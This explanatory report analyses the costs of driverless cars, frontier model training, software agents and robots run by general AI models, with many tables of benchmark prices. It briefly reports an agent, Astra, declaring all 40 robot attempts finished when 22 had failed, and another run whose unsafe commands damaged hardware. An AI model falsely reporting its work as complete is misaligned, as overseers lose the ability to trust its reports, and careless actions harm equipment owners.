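The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo's older Jaguar costs about $200,000 and its new Ojai van about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. The article puts the van alone at about $38,000. Waymo says the driving equipment for its latest system costs less than $20,000, under half the price of the previous set. The van and equipment together would then cost at most about $58,000, far below the bank's estimate. According to Sherwood News, the bank allowed about $85,000 for the equipment.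 The bank may have used older prices, or included installation and other work that Waymo leaves out. The savings had hardly begun by August, when only about 300 Ojais were in service.

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said when he presented it in 2024 that it would cost less than $30,000. That was a target for the selling price, so it is not directly comparable with an estimate of what Waymo pays. If both figures are roughly right, the 16,000 cars Waymo plans to add would cost about $2 billion as Ojais and $0.5 billion as Cybercabs. The difference of about $1.5 billion is less than Other Bets lost in one quarter. For a fleet of a million cars, the difference would be $95 billion, and a company with the more expensive car would find it hard to compete on price.

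Tesla's driverless service is much smaller so far. The company announced in early December that its robotaxis had covered ten million autonomous miles, but it did not say whether this included miles with a human supervisor, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Its last clear figure for unsupervised driving was just over a million miles in early September, up from 380,000 in late July. Even with no crashes, a million miles would show only that the crash rate was below three per million, not far under the human rate of 4.06.

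The Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) found that riders had seen only 518 of the registered cars on the road. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, while Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla across the country. Tesla is growing fast and may yet show that cameras are enough, but it still has to do the slow work of proving that its cheaper cars are safe.

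### What carries over to other robots

Driverless cars support part of the argument from expense. The fixed cost was enormous, and two of the three companies gave up before they had a business. But the third kept going, and its service more than tripled in a year. The sums also look smaller now that GM's whole investment in Cruise roughly matches Anthropic's estimated spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. A development cost of $20 billion would come to about $4.5 million per car in a fleet the size of Waymo's, but only $20,000 per car in a fleet of a million.

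In some ways cars were an easy case. Factories already made them cheaply, and roads have lanes, signs and rules. Training data was also easier to get, because human drivers use the same steering and brakes that the computer controls. Driverless cars took a long time even with these advantages, so a robot that can do any household chore may too, although its developers can start with much better models than Cruise had in 2016.

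How much testing it takes to prove safety depends on the job. A robot that folds boxes behind a fence can fail once in a thousand attempts without hurting anyone. By the same formula, 3,000 boxes without a failure would show that it fails less often than that, and at GEN-1's speed of 12 seconds a box, the test would take ten hours. The robot can also stop whenever it is unsure, which is dangerous for a car on a freeway.

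A home robot falls between the two. Its owner may not mind a badly folded towel, and will learn within days how often the robot folds one badly. But the same robot may carry a pan of hot oil past a child, and a two-legged one can fall over if it switches off. For accidents like these, the maker has the same problem as a carmaker, with even less data, because there is no good count of how often people have such accidents per hour of housework.

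## What does it cost to develop and run software agents?

Nearly all of a software agent's cost comes from the model that runs it, since it needs no motors or gears and nobody has to test it on public roads. Developing the best models costs billions of dollars a year, but running an agent on a single task may cost only a few dollars. Whether that is cheaper than paying a person depends mostly on how often the agent fails and how long it takes someone to check its work.

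### Estimating the cost of a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders usually work it out from the amount of arithmetic in the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The fraction gives the number of chip-hours. Peak speed is how many operations a chip can do per second, and utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu put utilization at 15 to 35% for most training and assume a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

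Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The chips in Denain and Wu's calculation do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at their peak. At 25% utilization, the run would take about 560 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.1 billion at $2 an hour. Across the full range of their assumptions, the cost would be between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. xAI owns many of its chips, so it probably paid less than the rental price.

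A company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to count towards each training run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted the value the chips lost during the run, plus the electricity. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones come out, or about $1.10 an hour for a $30,000 chip. By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million to train. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but it kept most of its value and could be used for other work afterwards. The $40 million figure is more useful for comparing models, though the $800 million matters to a company that has no chips yet.

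Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and forecast that it would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend implies a cost of about $300 million in mid-2025. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as theirs, so the comparable estimate for Grok 4 is about $550 million. Costs therefore seem to have grown a little faster than they expected, though the low end of the Grok 4 range would match their trend.

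### The final run is the smaller part

These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Before that, developers experiment with smaller models, use models to write training data, and train some models they never release. Denain and Wu compare what three companies spent on computing for all research with what they spent on final runs. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

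| Company | Period | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

Research therefore cost four to ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model took only 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run. The two findings may both be right, because Cottier and colleagues counted the work on one model, whereas Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers did. The costs of the final runs are estimates. Experiments waste more chip time than a final run does, so research took a smaller share of the computing than of the money.

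Staff pay is another large cost. For four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely, including GPT-4, it made up 29 to 49% of the development cost, including company shares given to employees. Electricity made up only 2 to 6%, so cheaper power would reduce the total only slightly.

Spending has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in the whole of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. These totals presumably include the computers that serve customers, so they overstate the cost of development. Matsuoka (2026) forecasts that one frontier training run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. The trend that Cottier and colleagues found would give about $14 billion. (How long investors will go on paying for such growth is a separate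 matter.)

### Why followers pay less

Matsuoka also expects the cost of matching the previous generation of frontier models to fall towards $5 million. If both forecasts are right, building a frontier model first will cost several thousand times as much as matching it a generation later.

Cheaper chips explain a little of this. At the rate of improvement that Cottier and colleagues assume, GPT-4's $40 million training run would have cost about $15 million three years later with no other change. Better training methods also lower the cost by reducing the number of operations, and a follower can read about many of these methods or hire somebody who knows them.

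A follower also learns from the leader's results. OpenAI had to pay for experiments that failed, but other developers can use the methods that worked without repeating those failures. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose.

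If followers need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax did spend a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are hard to estimate. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. The difference in total spending is clearer. MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI, and Z.ai about a twenty-third, although their models were not as good.

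Some developers release open-weight models, which anybody can download and adapt. A company that starts from one pays nothing for the original training. These models are weaker than the best ones but good enough for many jobs.

Followers can copy the next frontier model only if somebody pays to develop it, so the price of catching up is a poor guide to the cost of developing general AI for the first time. It does suggest that once somebody has paid, other companies can soon offer something similar.

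### How fast the price of a given ability falls

The same improvements lower the price of using a model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. This price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one of Roodman's examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a difficult science exam at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

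A 13-fold fall in a year is a 92% drop in cost. By comparison, the average cost of making a Unitree humanoid fell by 23% between 2024 and 2025. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries did.

Other researchers have found quite different rates of decline. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the fall at about thirtyfold in a year, based on measured costs per task. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

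Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much lower figure from 21,024 posted prices. After adjusting for model quality, he finds that the price of a token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models "reason" at length before they answer and so use more tokens.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Roodman follows a buyer who wants a fixed score and switches to whichever model reaches it most cheaply. Zhu's index covers the prices suppliers post across the whole market, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. A buyer who always moves to the newest reasoning model may get better work without ever paying less.

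Rapid price falls for a given benchmark score may also exaggerate the gain in useful ability, since developers can train a small, cheap model to do well on a well-known test. Zhu checked for a related problem by leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into the training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual price change shifted by 0.49 log points, two thirds the size of his main result. The price of a fixed ability is clearly falling, but it may not be falling 13-fold a year for the work employers want done.

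### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot. The agent takes a step, such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Quartz (2026) cites a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study which found that coding tasks done by agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code questions.

Much of this comes from rereading. At every step the model takes in the record of the work so far, and that record keeps growing. If each step adds k tokens, then over n steps the model reads

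k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 1,000 new tokens a step, a run of 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens and a run of 200 steps about 20 million. Doubling the length of the run makes the reading four times as long.

Suppliers reduce this cost by caching the results of processing the earlier part of the record. The model does not have to process those tokens again, and suppliers charge less for them. Agents can also replace a long record with a summary, but this may lose a detail that matters later.

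### What a day's work in physics costs

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear picture of cost per task. It contains 50 unpublished problems from physicists in many specialities. A leading expert in the right field could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem concerns how information escapes from a black hole. A published paper had solved a version in five dimensions, and one of its authors needed about a day to redo the calculation in four. An agent had to find or remember the paper, change the equations, and write a program to solve them.

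Each agent had web access and one attempt at each problem. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of correct answers.

| Agent's model | Correct, out of 50 | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 |
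| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 |

The GLM figures use list prices, but the researchers bought a flat-rate plan, which cost $180 in total for this test and another without web access.

GPT-6 Astra used about 750,000 tokens per problem. About 90% were cached text it had already read, and about 2% were text it wrote. DeepSeek's model used 27 times as many tokens but cost a third as much, so the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to cost.

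Assuming an eight-hour day, Astra cost about 30 cents for each hour of expert work it replaced. That is about a tenth of the low-cost case for a robot and less than a hundredth of the high-cost one. But this figure leaves out an important part of the work, because experts had already chosen the problems and stated them so that each had one definite answer. Chandra and colleagues think current agents lack a physicist's taste in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting one when stuck.

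### The price of an agent's hour

Agents cost more to run when they do more of the research themselves. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish and records the cost and length of each run. "Max" and "xhigh" are settings that control how much computation a model uses for thinking.

| Model | Average cost of a run | Average length | Cost per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|
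| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $26.91 | 1.73 hours | $15.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | $10.35 | 0.97 hours | $10.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | $2.79 | 0.42 hours | $6.64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.33 | 1.79 hours | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | $0.68 | 1.04 hours | $0.65 |

An hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, because the agent may do calculations that would take a person a day, or it may spend the hour on a mistake. Costs also vary a lot between runs. Half of Astra's runs at the highest setting cost $15.24 or less, but one in twenty cost more than $90. With GPT-5.6 Sol, moving up one setting nearly quadrupled the cost of a run.

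This helps explain why buyers disagree about which model is cheaper. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two contradictory cost comparisons of the same two models. It attributes the difference to the wording of the task, the thinking setting, the amount of caching, and the software that connects the model to its tools.

Epoch AI's work on chip supply gives a rough check on the hourly figures. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that if a fifth of the computing capacity produced through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The same hardware could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents, and a fifth of them, working nonstop, would supply 58 billion to 300 billion hours a year. Dividing revenue by hours, with both ranges at their widest, implies a price of $9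 to $92 an hour, and Astra's $15.55 is towards the lower end.

Chips are also getting better at running agents. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Unlike a robot's owner, someone who rents a model by the token pays nothing for idle hours and can run a hundred copies one day and none the next. The supplier still has to keep its chips busy, but it can share them among customers worldwide.

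### Adding failures and checking

These prices leave out failed attempts and checking. If a run succeeds with probability p, and somebody checks every result, then

expected cost per success = (run cost + checking cost) / p.

If a physicist takes an hour, at $50, to check each answer to the *TheoPhysEval* problems, a correct answer costs $94 from DeepSeek's model and $53 from Astra. DeepSeek's model, which looked cheapest before, is now much more expensive because the physicist spends so much time checking its wrong answers. Both are still far below the $400 cost of eight hours of the physicist's time.

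Checkers also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

Human checking can add to the cost of using AI for office work. In September 2025, OpenAI compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that the models were roughly 100 times cheaper, and that judges rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. But the cost figure included only the models' charges, not human oversight.

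In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated that the average task people brought to it would take a professional 1.4 hours without AI, at a labour cost of $55. If an AI model does such a task for 55 cents, the apparent saving is 99%. But if someone spends 20 minutes checking each attempt at the same wage, which costs about $13, and 47.6% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $28 and the saving falls to about half. This is only an illustration, because the success rate comes from different tasks. Anthropic's estimate that AI cuts the time for these tasks by 80% also leaves out any checking that people do outside the conversation.

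The Remote Labor Index measures success on work that clients have paid for. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and count it as a success only if a client would find it at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

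The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The next table uses assumed costs of $30 for a run, slightly more than Astra's average in *FrontierPhysics*, and $50 for someone to spend an hour checking the result. Under "retry", the client keeps running the agent until it succeeds. Under "try once", the client runs the agent once and pays a freelancer $600 if it fails.

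| Success rate | Retry until it works | Try once, then hire a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $3,200 | $665 |
| 15.8% | $506 | $585 |
| 41.3% | $194 | $432 |

At these costs, using the agent saves money when it succeeds more than 13.3% of the time, since $80 is 13.3% of $600. In late 2025, even a free agent would have wasted most clients' money, because the checking alone would have cost $2,000 per success, but by mid-2026 the agent was worth trying.

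The "retry" column is too optimistic because it assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. An agent that cannot animate a walking figure will probably fail again. The "try once" column is more realistic and shows a saving of 28% at the latest success rate. A client who can tell in advance which projects an agent can handle would save more.

Partly successful work is harder to price. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at their institute do regularly, such as graphic design and research planning. The best models earned 65% of the marks on average. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a follow-up in November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for an employee. Someone has to finish or correct such work, which may take anywhere from five minutes to longer than starting again.

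### Do costs rise with the length of the task?

Toby Ord worries that progress on longer tasks comes from spending ever more on each task. He thinks recent training improves models largely by making them think for longer and take more steps, which makes every use more expensive. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his argument and a reply to it.

Low costs on physics calculations are weak evidence against this, because Ord's measure uses tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time, and GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems in *TheoPhysEval*. Problems at the edge of its ability cost far more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the same model one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. It resolved two, and the other 66 attempts used up their budgets. The failures alone cost $19,800, or $9,900 for each conjecture resolved. That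 is thousands of times the cost of an answer in the physics test, though a mathematician might still call it cheap for a new theorem.

A simple model shows why costs climb near the edge. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. Let T be the length of task, in human hours, at which it succeeds half the time. It then succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). If running it costs r for each human hour of work and checking costs v, then

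expected cost = (rt + v) × 2^(t/T).

If T is 8 hours, r is $2 and v is $25, an 8-hour task costs $82, or about $10 an hour. A 32-hour task costs $1,424, or about $45 an hour, because only one attempt in 16 succeeds. A better model with a T of 16 hours would do the 32-hour task for $356, so a model can cost much more per token and still save money on long tasks. The calculation assumes that a failed agent starts over. Agents that save their work and test it as they go should cost less.

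In a reply to Ord summarised by gu-log, Jean-Stanislas Denain, who also co-wrote the analysis of research spending, argues that the price of any given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. This is compatible with Ord's point, since each new record can cost more than the last while matching old records gets cheaper. They disagree about what this means for a user, which depends on how long the user has to wait for the price to fall.

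If an ability costs R times too much when it first appears, and its price falls g-fold a year, it becomes affordable after ln R / ln g years:

| Fall in price | 10 times too expensive | 100 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 5-fold a year | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 2-fold a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

At Roodman's rate, even a very expensive ability would become affordable in less than two years. At the rate Zhu finds for tokens, it could take most of a decade. If the price per completed task stays level, as in Zhu's other result, waiting won't make the ability more affordable. The faster rates come mostly from short questions with definite answers, so they may overstate how quickly prices fall for a project that takes a person several weeks.

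Waiting also lowers only the computing cost. In the freelance example, even if the agent were free to run, retrying until it worked would still cost $121 in checking per success at a 41.3% success rate. To lower that cost, developers have to make agents fail less often or make their work quicker to check.

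## Can general software models make robots cheaper to build?

Robots, like software agents, have to recognise objects, understand instructions and recover from mistakes, and the developers of general models have already paid to develop much of this ability. A robot maker can use such a model as the starting point for a robot foundation model, as a planner that directs a smaller controller, or to do some of its engineers' programming. These uses mainly reduce F, the fixed cost of developing a robot, and have much less effect on the cost of building each one.

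### Turning a general model into a robot model

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and produces text. Developers can train it further on recordings of robots until it produces movement commands instead. It already recognises everyday objects, so it mostly has to learn how to move from the recordings.

A general model can also make some of the recordings. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra operate simulated robots by writing and running short programs. They then trained Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, on 5,658 successful runs. This raised Qwen3.6's success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, from 8.3% to 62.3%, compared with 82.5% for Astra. None of the test tasks had appeared in the training runs. A newer open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 48% without this training, so the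 free models that developers can start from are improving too.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A walking robot needs its joints corrected about 83 times a second to stay upright. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that general models could give only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulator while the models generated each command, but no model could make a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor.

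The usual solution is to split the work between a small trained controller, which moves the joints many times a second, and the general model, which occasionally sets where the robot should go. With a ready-made walking controller, the models could steer a robot dog through simple surroundings, but they got lost when the task required memory of where they had been.

The split worked less well with a robot arm. The general model could accept, change or replace each movement that a small robot model proposed. On familiar tasks, every general model did worse than the small model alone, partly because some overruled good proposals. On three new tasks that the small model always failed, the best general models sometimes succeeded.

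That was in July 2026, and by November the results were much better. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent controls the arm for part of a task and hands over to a small controller for the rest. This system succeeded in 98.4% of trials on the RoboTwin tasks, compared with 72% for an earlier one. Replacing only the small controller raised the earlier system's success rate to 93%, while improving only the handover raised it to 86%. A good small controller therefore still matters a great deal, and training one costs money.

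### Project Fetch

According to Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots in use follow scripted or teleoperated routines. Engineers have to write the scripts and connect each robot to its sensors. An agent that can do this work would save money even on robots that don't learn.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment with eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts. Anthropic randomly assigned them to two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude, and gave each team a robot dog. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller to make the dog bring back a beach ball. Next they had to connect a computer to the dog, get data from its camera and lidar, and write their own program to drive it. Finally, they had to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

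The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog. The other team believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. But the other team was faster at writing its driving program and at tracking the dog's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself.

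*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction, and approved Claude's commands and its move to each new task. Claude completed four of the tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The earlier team with Claude had taken 181 minutes on the same four tasks, and the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes.

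If all four people worked throughout, the slower team spent 24 hours of labour on these tasks, or $2,400 at $100 an hour. Ten minutes of one researcher's time would cost about $17 at that rate. Anthropic did not publish the token cost, but it would have to be very high to cancel this saving.

Claude still could not fetch the ball. It could walk the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. None of the tasks required writing a new controller for the dog's joints, which is harder.

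This was a small experiment run by the company that sells Claude. The volunteers also used Claude every day, so losing it may have slowed them down more than it would other people. Still, connecting to unfamiliar hardware adds to the cost of installing robots, and Claude made that cost much smaller.

### Learning 50 tasks in simulation

*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether a general model could learn the 50 RoboTwin tasks without further training. For each task, the model studied one demonstration and wrote notes on which objects mattered, how to grip them and the order of the steps. It practised on the demonstrated scene, then on new ones. When it failed on a new scene, the model took on a separate reviewing role, in which it received a diagnosis and edited the notes. The system kept the edits only if a retry succeeded.

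The researchers then froze the notes and ran 20 trials of each task on scenes the model had not practised on. Half of the scenes had random lighting, textures and clutter. The costs below are at list prices and cover the learning and the 1,000 trials.

| Model | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per trial | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 77.9% | $308 | $0.31 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.1% | $739 | $0.74 | $0.95 |
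| GPT-6.1-Sol | 83.4% | $1,911 | $1.91 | $2.29 |

Sol succeeded 55 more times than Luna, at a cost of about $29 per extra success, which is worth paying only if failures are expensive. Most of the money went to the trials. Learning cost about $2 per task with Luna and $12 with Sol, much less than the cost of an hour of usable teleoperation.

The best conventionally trained model learned from 50 demonstrations per task and had an average success rate of 61.7%. It did almost as well as Sol on plain scenes, but its success rate halved when the scenery varied. Much of Sol's skill seems to come from its general training, since on a sample of ten tasks it succeeded 68% of the time with only the instruction and 78.5% when it also had the demonstration and practice.

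The prices leave out the engineers who built the system and the 16 graphics cards that ran the simulator and its supporting software. They also leave out the resets, judging and repairs that a real robot would need. The tasks included no cloth or cables. A typical trial with Sol took 6.4 minutes, and about 80% of that was waiting for the model.

Fang and colleagues also adapted Sol's notes to a real two-armed robot of a different design. The robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts at four fairly simple tasks. It pressed a bell every time but stacked two bowls in only six of ten attempts.

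Jia and colleagues found a much larger gap with another method, in which an agent writes a program that then runs without further help and uses no tokens. The programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 on a real arm, even after the agent had corrected them using real-world attempts.

### What general models cost on real robots

The same researchers got much better results when Astra kept control throughout, checking the result of each movement and rewriting its programs as needed. They also tested a faster version that grouped several movements together, so Astra had to reason less often. Times and costs are averages for successful runs.

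| Task | Original version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10, 37 min, $16.62 | 5 of 5, 8 min, $3.82 |
| Turn six dice to a chosen number | 10 of 10, 38 min, $21.07 | 5 of 5, 17 min, $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10, 11 min, $8.24 | 4 of 5, 4 min, $1.69 |
| Fold a towel, one side at a time | 5 of 5, 51 min, $24.14 | Not tested |

These success rates are impressive for a model with no training on the tasks, but $24 to fold a towel is more than any business would pay.

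Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave nine general models six tasks on a real two-armed robot, with a limit of 40 actions per attempt. They gave partial credit for subtasks, such as putting one object into a safe. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%. Multiplying their figures for speed and cost gives the price of an hour of each model's control:

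| Model | Subtasks per hour | Model cost per subtask | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 54.4 | $4.51 | $245 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.5 | $1.22 | $43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | $0.97 | $7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.4 | $0.38 | $5 |

In the expensive case earlier, the robot and its supervisor cost $11.70 an hour, so controlling the robot with the fastest model would cost about 21 times as much.

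The lowest cost per subtask fell by a factor of 6.2 between models released in July and September 2026, although that trend is based on only three models. The best score doubled about every 54 days, but it can double only once more before it reaches the maximum.

Giving the model guidance can also lower the cost. In *CAPEX* (2026), Astra succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts at two tasks on a real two-armed robot, at $1.64 per success. With a support system that included written guidance on gripping, it succeeded in 40 of 42, at $0.65 per success. Without that system, it declared all 40 attempts finished, and a person had to identify the 22 failures. Harder tasks cost far more. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a set of simulated tests, Astra's attempts cost an average of $27.60 and 53.5% succeeded, or about $52 per success.

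A slow robot can be expensive to use even when its control software is cheap. In another of Jia and colleagues' tests, Astra took 413 seconds and $2.49 of tokens to pack four objects into a box. If a person could do this in ten seconds, replacing an hour of that person's work would take about $900 of tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did the same job on a local computer in 582 seconds, without token charges. But at $6.70 an hour for the machine and its energy, the robot alone would still cost $390 for each hour of human work it replaced.

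### Waiting, touching and breaking things

Waiting for a model can also strain the robot. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to respond while the robot's arms were held out that an arm overheated and ended the attempt. In a busier place, the scene may change before the model responds.

Robots can retry failed tasks more easily in simulation than in the real world. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that allowing Astra ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, a demanding set of simulated tasks, to 81.9%. The researchers could not easily do the same with real robots because of safety and mechanical limits. When Leet and colleagues' robot squeezed a pen lid and sent it shooting out of reach, more thinking could not get it back.

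Mistakes can also damage the robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ended its tests on real arms after 33 trials because Astra's unsafe commands had damaged the hardware, according to Leet and colleagues. One repair could easily cost more than the tokens for all 33 trials.

Precise contact and soft materials remain difficult for general models, though perhaps not for robots as such. Benjie Holson, who devised the test for humanoids mentioned earlier, told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to need force sensors. But Physical Intelligence's robots learned both tasks from video and hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. This counts against Brooks's view of touch, but the demonstrations still cost money.

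More joints make control harder too. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models completed none of 25 hard simulated tasks. On easier tasks, their only success with a humanoid was in football, where Claude Opus 5.5's robot kicked the ball while falling over.

### Which parts of the bill fall

General software models should make robots cheaper to program, connect and teach. This would hardly change Unitree's prices, since it spent only about $740 per robot on research and development in 2025. Agility has much more to gain because it has sold few robots.

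By Agility's figures, half of the $400,000 cost of owning a Digit for five years goes to deployment, software and maintenance. If AI agents did the $20,000 of deployment work for free and halved the $180,000 charge for software and maintenance, the total would fall to $290,000. The robot itself would still cost $200,000, because agents do not make its motors and gears cheaper.

The onboard computer is one part that might get cheaper. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that a model in a data center could control any robot with an internet connection, without new chips in the robot. But even at Gemini 3.8 Flash's $5 an hour, 2,000 hours of work a year would use about $10,000 of tokens. That is more than the onboard computer costs in the $50,000 parts bill, and a walking robot would still need its own fast controller.

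It therefore makes more sense to use an expensive general model during development, to write code and produce demonstrations, and a small, fast model for the daily work. If that also makes the robot faster and reduces the supervision it needs, an hour of its work could cost much less even though the robot's price stays the same.

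## Will expensive robots limit what general AI can do?

Suppose developers build general AI while robots stay slow, clumsy and expensive. The AI could design a bridge or propose a drug, but people would still have to pour the concrete and run the trials. How much this matters depends partly on how much physical work robots can already do, and at what price.

### What robots can do

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks as it stood in February 2026. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and they counted only robots that work without human control. They then put each task in one of five categories:

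| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
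| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

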